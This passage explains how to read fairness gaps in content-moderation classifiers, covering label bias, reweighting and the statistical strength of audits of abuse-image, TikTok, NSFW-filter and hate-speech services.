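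Sap and colleagues studied two widely used collections, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, that paid online workers had labelled. They estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English. In the first collection, this correlated with the label "offensive" (r = 0.42), and in the second with "abusive" (r = 0.35). They then trained a classifier on each. The first had these results:

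| Tweets | Accuracy | Inoffensive tweets wrongly labelled offensive | Toxic tweets wrongly labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% | 1.1% |
| White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% | 7.9% |

The classifier was more accurate for writers of African American English than for other writers, but it also had a far higher false positive rate for them. This was possible because the workers had labelled most tweets in this collection offensive, so errors on the few inoffensive ones barely affected accuracy.

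The correlations do not prove that the labels were wrong, since the collections could have included more offensive tweets in one dialect than in the other. Sap and colleagues got more direct evidence from an experiment in which new workers rated 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each version of the task. Without extra information, 42.5% of the ratings of tweets in African American English said that the tweet could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when the workers saw the tweet's likely dialect and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have held back from calling tweets offensive to avoid seeming prejudiced.

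The workers also disagreed with one another. When asked whether a tweet could offend anyone, two workers gave the same answer 76% of the time. Later work on images found that labels can differ systematically by group even when the subject is harmless. About 30% of the "shower" photographs from Asia that Hall and colleagues examined showed a bucket or basin, compared with fewer than 5% of those from Europe. A model that fails to recognise a bucket as a shower would seem to work badly for Asia.

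If the labels are skewed, the error rates are too, and the test can get the verdict backwards. Suppose 900 of 1,000 tweets in African American English are harmless and 100 are offensive, but raters also label 180 of the harmless ones offensive:

| Classifier | Measured false positive rate | True false positive rate | Measured false negative rate | True false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the raters | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
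| Always right | 0% | 0% | 64% | 0% |

A classifier that shares the raters' bias scores perfectly, while one without that bias seems to miss most of the offensive tweets. The 46.3% false positive rate that Sap and colleagues measured may be too low, because harmless tweets that the raters called offensive could not count as false positives.

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that models wrongly declared patients from underserved groups healthy more often than other patients. They suspected that the models had learned from doctors who underdiagnosed those groups. But the test data came from the same records as the training data. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* (2022), Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker argue that if the doctors'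 mistakes made the training labels unreliable, they made the test labels unreliable too, so this test cannot show whether the models are fair.

### Why the best possible classifier can show a gap

Accurate labels would not make the error rates equal. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) consider an ideal model that gives each item its true probability of being harmful, given the model's inputs. They show that even this model will generally perform differently across groups if the groups differ in the real world.

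Suppose there are two kinds of posts. Of the plain ones, 5% are harmful, and of the ambiguous ones, 60%. These shares are the same for both groups, but group B has more ambiguous posts. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible will flag every ambiguous post and no plain one:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain posts | 900 | 500 |
| Ambiguous posts | 100 | 500 |
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 40 of 895 (4.5%) | 200 of 675 (29.6%) |
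| Harmful posts missed | 45 of 105 (42.9%) | 25 of 325 (7.7%) |

The classifier treats each kind of post the same way, whichever group the post concerns. Yet B has over six times A's false positive rate, and A has over five times B's false negative rate. A rule that ignores the group could equalize the false positive rates only by flagging plain and ambiguous posts equally often, which would make it useless.

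Real data sets have such differences. Bernhardt and colleagues report that in one of the X-ray collections, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no signs of disease, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of younger women. They would expect a single threshold for everyone to produce unequal error rates, and the largest increases in false positives were mainly among young patients.

What an evaluator should adjust for depends on how the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues work through several cases for models that do not use the group as an input:

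| How the groups differ | Example | What accounts for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Different content, but the same content is equally likely to be harmful | One group has more ambiguous posts | The content |
| Different shares of harmful posts, which look the same in both groups | One group attracts more abuse of the usual kind | Whether the post is harmful |
| The link between content and harm differs | One group has reclaimed a slur | Neither of these alone |

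In the second case, the groups have the same false positive and false negative rates and differ only on measures such as precision. In the third, a model that ignores the group can be wrong about the same words for one group and right for another, which is a problem to fix.

### Adjusting for the mix of items

To adjust for such differences, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the test set. To check group B in the example with plain and ambiguous posts, an evaluator weights each post by B's share of posts of that kind, which is 500 of 1,400 for plain posts and 500 of 600 for ambiguous ones. The weighted test set then has the same mix as B, half plain and half ambiguous, and its false positive rate is 29.6%. This matches B's own rate, so the mix accounts for the whole gap. If B's rate were five points higher than the weighted one, those five points would need another explanation. Evaluators can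 also resample the test set. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues explored this approach for gaps by race and sex.

Pfohl and colleagues tried reweighting on census records from California. One model predicted who earns more than $50,000 a year, as did 50% of white people and 20% of Hispanic people in the data. Differences in age, education, occupation and similar characteristics explained much of the racial gaps in that model's performance. Another model predicted which low-income people had public health insurance. Such differences generally did not explain the racial gaps in its performance, and adding race as an input improved its predictions for nearly every group.

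Reweighting can also hide a classifier's flaws. If a developer trained it on too few ambiguous posts, it may handle them badly for everyone. Group B would suffer most, but the adjusted gap would still be zero. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method does not separate such a failure from errors no model could avoid, and they recommend using it alongside the ordinary subgroup report.

It also assumes that the test items represent those the classifier will process in use. In one of their simulations, the data include 80% of the negative cases from both groups, but only 50% of the positive cases from one group and 25% from the other. Suppose moderated posts were selected in the same way, and half of each group's posts were harmful. In the selected data, only 38% of the first group's posts and 24% of the second's would be harmful. A model trained on these data would underestimate the danger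 for both groups, especially the second. A test on other items selected in the same way would not reveal the mistake. To correct for it, the evaluator has to know or assume how the selection worked.

### What affected people experience

There is a good argument for leading with the worst-served group whatever the cause of its errors. If a site wrongly removes 30% of the harmless posts about group B, those posts are gone whether the cause is ambiguous wording, a badly placed threshold or careless raters. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that patients may likewise suffer equally whatever the reason for a wrong diagnosis. The mix of items can also result from unfair treatment. Pfohl and colleagues note that unequal living conditions contribute to the health differences between racial groups that make medical models perform unequally.

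Barocas and colleagues distinguish showing that a gap exists from finding its cause, two goals that are often confused in this dispute. The raw error rate can show whether a gap exists, provided that the labels are right and the test items resemble real ones. It should come first in a report, because an adjusted gap of zero would not show how many of group B's posts disappear.

A developer needs to know what caused a gap to choose a remedy. Bernhardt and colleagues say that new thresholds or a reweighted training set can correct gaps that come from the mix of items, whereas wrong labels require relabeling the data. In the example with ambiguous posts, no classifier with the same information could make fewer errors, but human reviewers who can see the rest of the conversation might. If a site sent them every ambiguous post, group B would benefit most.

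## What audits of content classifiers show once sample sizes are counted

For a few real classifiers, researchers and companies have published enough to work out how many test items each error rate is based on, or at least a minimum. Four such audits cover abuse images, TikTok clips, sexual-image filters, and hate speech. The largest gap in one audit is a difference of two clips, while other gaps are far too wide to be due to chance.

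### A 23-point gap for abuse images

The main gap in OpenAI's figures is in recall, which was 61.3% for abuse images tagged as Black and 84.5% for the next-lowest racial group. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the test images came from past cases.

The percentages alone rule out some group sizes. A recall of 61.3% needs at least 31 images, and one of 84.5% needs at least 58. The table starts from these minimums and shows how certain the result would be with two, ten and a hundred times as many images:

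| Abuse images tagged Black | Abuse images in the next-lowest group | 95% interval for the 61.3% | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 58 | 44% to 76% | 4 to 42 points |
| 62 | 116 | 49% to 72% | 10 to 37 points |
| 310 | 580 | 56% to 67% | 17 to 29 points |
| 3,100 | 5,800 | 60% to 63% | 21 to 25 points |

Even with the minimum numbers, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the classifier really caught 85% of the images in every group, a group of 31 would do this badly in about one test in 900. The Black-tagged group stands out because it came last, and the lowest of several groups is more likely to do this badly by chance than a group chosen in advance. But even with five groups of 31, at least one would do this badly in only about one test in 180.

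That calculation treats the 85% as known. Fisher's exact test doesn't make that assumption, and it gives a p-value of about 0.02 for 31 and 58 images. That is too high to pass a Bonferroni correction for all ten pairs among five groups. The same gap would pass with twice as many images in each group (62 and 116).

The highest recall, 90.3%, is less certain because it could come from as few as 31 images, which would give an interval of 75% to 97%. OpenAI would need about 510 abuse images in each of the two groups to distinguish a true recall of 84.5% from one of 90.3% with 80% power.

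All these figures would be less certain if several images came from one case, because the classifier may tend to catch or miss them together. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of items:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of images per case, and ρ is how strongly results within a case agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If 310 images came from 31 cases with ten each, and ρ were 0.5, they would give about as much information as 56 independent images. Removing duplicates would not make the images independent, because different images from one case can share lighting and a camera.

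### What else could explain it

Testing more images would not reveal the cause of the gap. The images tagged as Black might be harder to classify for reasons such as poor resolution. Suppose the classifier catches 92% of clear images and 50% of unclear ones, whatever the race of the child. Image quality would then explain the whole gap only if about 73% of the Black-tagged images were unclear, compared with 18% in the next-lowest group. If the classifier caught only 20% of unclear images, the shares needed would be 43% and 10%. Differences that large are possible, and people with access to the images could check for them.

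Tagging mistakes would also have to be very lopsided to explain the gap. For every 100 images tagged as showing Black children, the classifier missed about 39. To bring recall up to 84.5%, about 27 of those 39 would have to show children who are not Black, and all 61 images it caught would have to be tagged correctly. Alternatively, taggers would have to have overlooked about 150 images of Black children for every 100 they tagged, and the classifier would have to have caught all 150. Mistakes unrelated to the classifier's outputs would probably have narrowed the gap.

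Changing the threshold affects the size of the gap more than the order of the groups. If the scores of abuse images follow a bell curve of the same width in both groups, lowering the threshold by one standard deviation would raise recall from 61.3% to about 90% in the Black-tagged group and from 84.5% to about 98% in the other. The Black-tagged group would still have lower recall, but the gap would shrink to about eight points, and reviewers would have more false positives to check.

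Rodriguez and colleagues say nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because other developers don't publish model cards. They expect classifiers trained on other data, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, to perform differently. Customers have few alternatives, since François and colleagues count fewer than five commercial classifiers for previously unidentified material.

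A company that publishes a bad figure can look worse than a competitor that publishes none, which discourages companies from publishing. Rodriguez and colleagues name fear of criticism and liability as a major obstacle to publication. The gap is not evidence that OpenAI's classifier is less fair than the others.

### A TikTok classifier and two clips

In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak audited MTikGuard, a published classifier meant to keep TikTok safe for children. It combines video frames, speech and on-screen text into one decision. The processed training data was never public, so they rebuilt the system from the original videos and the published description. They then tested it on 790 clips, 200 of them harmless.

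Their groups are languages, not demographic groups. Software detected Vietnamese in 482 clips and English in 234, and could not confidently identify the language of the other 74. Some of the counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Language | Harmless clips wrongly flagged | Harmful clips missed |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 14 of 142 (9.9%) | 16 of 340 (4.7%) |
| English | 4 of 46 (8.7%) | 4 of 188 (2.1%) |
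| Unknown | 2 of 12 (16.7%) | 0 of 62 (0%) |

The smallest group ranks worst for false positives and best for false negatives. If the classifier had wrongly flagged one of that group's twelve harmless clips instead of two, the group's false positive rate would have been 8.3%, and it would have ranked best on both measures.

Neither result would be surprising if the classifier had the same error rates in every language. With a false positive rate of 10%, it would wrongly flag two or more of twelve harmless clips in 34% of tests. If it missed harmful clips in every language at its overall rate of 3.4%, it would miss none of 62 in about 12% of tests.

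Subasi and Chudziak count a gap as real only if it is at least five percentage points and remains significant after a Holm correction. The largest gap in false positive rates, between the unknown and English groups, is 7.97 points, but it isn't significant even before the correction (p = 0.59). They estimate the power of this comparison at about 11%. The unknown group's true false positive rate would have to be around 45% to 50% for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference from English.

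The result therefore gives almost no reassurance either. If the true rates matched the measured ones, a test would need about 270 harmless clips in each group to have 80% power. Only 12 of the 74 clips in the unknown group are harmless, so at that rate the evaluator would need nearly 1,700 clips of unknown language. Even then, it would be unclear who was affected, because the group consists of clips whose language the software failed to identify.

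Subasi and Chudziak also looked for differences at earlier stages, where they could use many more clips. The classifier cuts off the combined speech and on-screen text after 64 word pieces, the short fragments it divides text into. Vietnamese needs 6.9% more pieces per character. The median Vietnamese clip keeps 57.4% of its text, and the median English clip keeps 76.2%. Both differences remained significant after correction, although the second only narrowly (p = 0.042).

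This is good evidence that the classifier processes less of the text from a typical Vietnamese clip, but it does not show that the cut causes more wrong verdicts, because nobody retrained the system with a higher limit. The video may supply enough information to make up for the missing text, or the effect on verdicts may be real but too small to detect with so few harmless clips.

A second test is harder to interpret. Subasi and Chudziak trained a simple model to predict a clip's language group from the classifier's internal representation of either the text or the video. With the text, it scored 0.71 out of 1, well above the 0.30 it scored after they shuffled the language labels. With the video, it did no better than chance. But representations of Vietnamese and English text would probably differ even in a fair classifier.

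They also tried removing one kind of input at a time. Without the video, the classifier flagged every clip, so the gap in false positive rates fell to zero. It was still right 74.7% of the time because 74.7% of the clips in the test set were harmful. Measuring only the gap would have made this useless version look perfectly fair.

### Filters for sexual images

For some classifiers, the direction of a gap between groups is clear. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three filters for "not safe for work" images: one used to filter the RedCaps image collection, one that the developers of the LAION-5B collection supplied to its users, and one included in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The results may not apply to current filters.

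Leu and colleagues used only harmless pictures of people, so every flag was a false positive, and a group's error rate was its number of flagged images divided by its total number of images. The pictures came from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) and Microsoft's COCO. Annotators had labelled the perceived gender and skin tone of the people in both collections, and their perceived age in GCC.

| Filter | GCC: 4,037 images of women | GCC: 7,069 images of men | COCO: 3,611 images of women | COCO: 8,017 images of men |
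|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The largest gap, 17.9 points, is about 29 times its standard error. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, since the total number of flagged images implies a rate of about 1.2% for men instead of 0.7%, but the gap would still be over 17 points. In five of the six comparisons, the filter wrongly flagged images of women more often than images of men, by at least three standard errors. In the sixth, CLIP-distance on COCO, the two rates were practically equal.

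Two further checks suggest the problem lies in how the filters respond to women. CLIP-classifier wrongly flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people. Leu and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image most influenced its classification. Women's faces stood out for all three filters, though less so for CLIP-distance, which also mistook sausages and doughnuts for sexual content.

All three filters also wrongly flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people. Leu and colleagues urge caution because there were about eight times as many images of lighter-skinned people. The imbalance alone is not a serious problem, since GCC had 1,048 images of darker-skinned people. CLIP-classifier wrongly flagged 8.4% of images of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of images of darker-skinned people, a difference of about 12 standard errors. But NSFW-CNN's rate for darker-skinned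 people was based on a single wrongly flagged image.

A more serious concern is that the two sets of images may have contained different shares of women. To explain the whole gap in CLIP-classifier's results, women would have to appear in about 43% of the images of lighter-skinned people and only 7% of the other images. That difference would be extreme, but a smaller one could explain part of the gap. A table that broke down the results by both gender and skin tone would show whether it does.

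The ranking by age is much weaker. These counts follow from the published percentages:

| Filter | Under 15 (745 images) | 15–29 (2,535) | 30–64 (2,980) | 65 and over (223) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 8 (1.1%) | 23 (0.9%) | 11 (0.4%) | 0 (0%) |
| CLIP-classifier | 9 (1.2%) | 312 (12.3%) | 105 (3.5%) | 0 (0%) |
| CLIP-distance | 68 (9.1%) | 172 (6.8%) | 119 (4.0%) | 13 (5.8%) |

Leu and colleagues' table shows that children have the third-highest false positive rate with CLIP-classifier, far below the rate for people aged 15 to 29. This contradicts their conclusion that children have the highest rate with two of the filters and the second highest with the other. They also name the wrong filter as the one for which young adults fare worst.

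Children do rank worst with the other two filters, but the differences are too small to be sure. With NSFW-CNN, their rate is only 0.2 points above that of young adults and comes from eight images. With CLIP-distance, the difference is 2.3 points, with a p-value of about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for comparisons between six pairs of age groups. There is stronger evidence that young adults have more false positives than people aged 30 to 64 with all three filters.

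Two of the filters, NSFW-CNN and CLIP-classifier, seem to serve people over 65 best, with no false positives on 223 images. If seniors had the same true rate as people aged 30 to 64, NSFW-CNN would still make no errors on that many images 44% of the time, so its result doesn't establish a difference between the two groups. For CLIP-classifier, the chance is about 0.03%, so that filter almost certainly flags seniors less often than people aged 30 to 64. For CLIP-distance, the interval for seniors' false positive rate runs from 3.4% to 9.7%, which includes the measured rates of all three other age groups.

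Leu and colleagues did not measure false negatives, partly because downloading and storing sexual images raises ethical problems. A group with few false positives in their audit could still have many false negatives.

### Five hate speech services

The order of the groups changes most between test sets in the largest of the four audits, *Lost in Moderation*. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw (Perspective), using text from four datasets: Civil Comments, HateXplain, ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC).

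The samples from the four collections contain about 105,000 texts, not five million. Sending each text to all five services takes about 524,000 queries. The rest of the five million queries came from repeats and from experiments that altered texts to see which words affected the scores.

Each group's error rate is calculated from even fewer texts. For Jewish people, ToxiGen supplied 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts. The group tests on HateXplain used 1,748 texts, half of them harmless, across six groups, or an average of about 146 harmless texts per group. With that many texts, a false positive rate of 40%, close to the lowest overall rate of any service on HateXplain, would have a standard error of about four percentage points. Civil Comments had more, with around 1,200 harmless texts per group.

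Hartmann and colleagues found that the services tended to wrongly flag content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, reclaimed slurs, and replies that challenge hate speech. The services also missed much of the hate speech without slurs or explicit insults, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. Most often missed hate speech against disabled people.

One result is too extreme to be explained by a small sample. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Only 200 were hateful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. That is a false positive rate of at least 92.5%, compared with 39.1% for the whole ToxiGen sample.

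A badly placed threshold could explain only part of this very high false positive rate. Hartmann and colleagues also calculated a pinned AUC for each group, using a test set made up half of texts about the group and half of texts drawn from the whole collection. Google's value for Jewish people on ToxiGen was 49%, about the same as guessing, so no threshold would have separated hateful from harmless texts well.

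Perspective had the opposite problem on ToxiGen as a whole. It missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones, but its AUC was 82.9%, so a lower threshold would have caught much more hate. A table of error rates at one threshold would make both services look bad without showing that Perspective is much easier to fix.

The choice of collection changed which groups did worst. The table gives the pinned AUC for LGBTQIA+ people and its rank among the groups tested:

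| Service | Civil Comments (8 groups) | HateXplain (6 groups) | ToxiGen (8 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 85%, worst | 90%, best | 69%, second worst |
| Google | 60%, fourth worst | 83%, best | 57%, fourth worst |
| Microsoft | 60%, second worst | 75%, second worst | 49%, worst |
| OpenAI | 72%, worst | 95%, best | 86%, middle |
| Perspective | 86%, worst | 89%, middle | 73%, second worst |

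OpenAI's service did worst on LGBTQIA+ people in one collection and best in another. Chance explains some of the small differences between groups, such as Amazon's 85% for LGBTQIA+ people and 86% for Black people on Civil Comments. But it can hardly explain a change from 72% to 95%, which probably reflects how much the texts differ. Civil Comments contains long comments from news sites, HateXplain contains short posts, and ToxiGen contains partly machine-written statements that express prejudice indirectly.

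Even the group that gets the most accurate moderation varies by dataset. Hartmann and colleagues say that women consistently did. But on ToxiGen, OpenAI's service had its lowest pinned AUC for women (82%) and its highest for disabled people (93%). A site should test a service on the site's own posts to learn which users the service will fail.

For the overall results on Civil Comments and ToxiGen, Hartmann and colleagues kept only texts on which all annotators agreed. Disputed texts are probably harder to classify, and real sites receive many of them, so this selection likely makes the services look more accurate than they are in practice.

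Hartmann and colleagues also compared 34 pairs of neutral sentences that differed only in the identity word, to rule out wrong labels and differences in the mix of texts. If a service scores the two sentences in a pair differently, the word must be the cause. This comparison shows a cause more clearly than an error rate does, but it is a weaker guide to how many real posts the service gets wrong.

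At least one of the services has changed since. OpenAI's *Omni Moderation Information for Developers* describes training examples made from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence is hateful if the subject is a demographic group and harmless if it is an object such as a "black blanket". In an earlier version of the model, adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised a combined score for precision and recall on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. OpenAI says this reduced bias "to some degree". Only a new audit would show whether the same groups still fare worst.

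### Which findings are firm

The audits use different measures, but the size of each main gap relative to its standard error can be compared:

| Classifier | Gap | Items in the two groups | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's abuse image classifier | 23 points in recall, Black-tagged images and next-lowest group | At least 31 and 58 | At least 2.3 |
| MTikGuard | 8 points in false positive rate, unknown language and English | 12 and 46 | 0.7 |
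| CLIP-classifier, on GCC | 18 points in false positive rate, women and men | 4,037 and 7,069 | 29 |
| Google's service, on ToxiGen | At least 53 points in false positive rate, Jewish people and everyone | 200 and about 3,900 | At least 26 |

Google's result shows that a few hundred items can be plenty when the gap is very wide. An audit's total size is a poor guide to how many items each comparison uses. Only 58 of MTikGuard's 790 clips counted toward its main comparison, and the hate speech audit made five million queries but had fewer than 200 harmless texts for some groups.

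A gap of many standard errors can still be specific to one test set, as the results for LGBTQIA+ people show. Repeating the comparison on different material protects best against this. CLIP-classifier's gap between women and men appeared in both image collections. Google's pinned AUC for Jewish people was poor in all three text collections for which Hartmann and colleagues give group scores (49% on ToxiGen, 31% on HateXplain and 58% on Civil Comments).

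OpenAI's result has not been replicated in this way. Testing the classifier on a separate collection, such as the UK's database, would probably be more informative than adding images from the same source. If the gap also appeared there, with different taggers and a different mix of images, most alternative explanations would be much less plausible.

The TikTok comparison needs a different label from the others. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, would require a platform to state in advance how much evidence a check needs and to report any part of its moderation with too little evidence as uninformative, not as clean. By that rule, MTikGuard's false positive rate for clips of unknown language would be labelled uninformative rather than a disparity or a pass.

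Agarwal and colleagues also propose using successful appeals as evidence, which requires no test set. When a platform reverses a removal after reviewing the same evidence under the same rules, it admits that the removal was wrong. Successful appeals therefore set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, however few people appeal. If a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals, at least 4.7% were wrong, provided the reversals were correct. A platform that had promised an error rate of at most 3% would have broken that promise, even if a third of the reversals were mistakes.

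Comparing appeal reversals across demographic groups could expose a serious problem that a small test set would miss, but it could not rank the groups. Suppose a platform reverses 4% of its removals of one group's posts and 2% of another's. The second group could still have a higher rate of wrongful removals if its members appeal less often.
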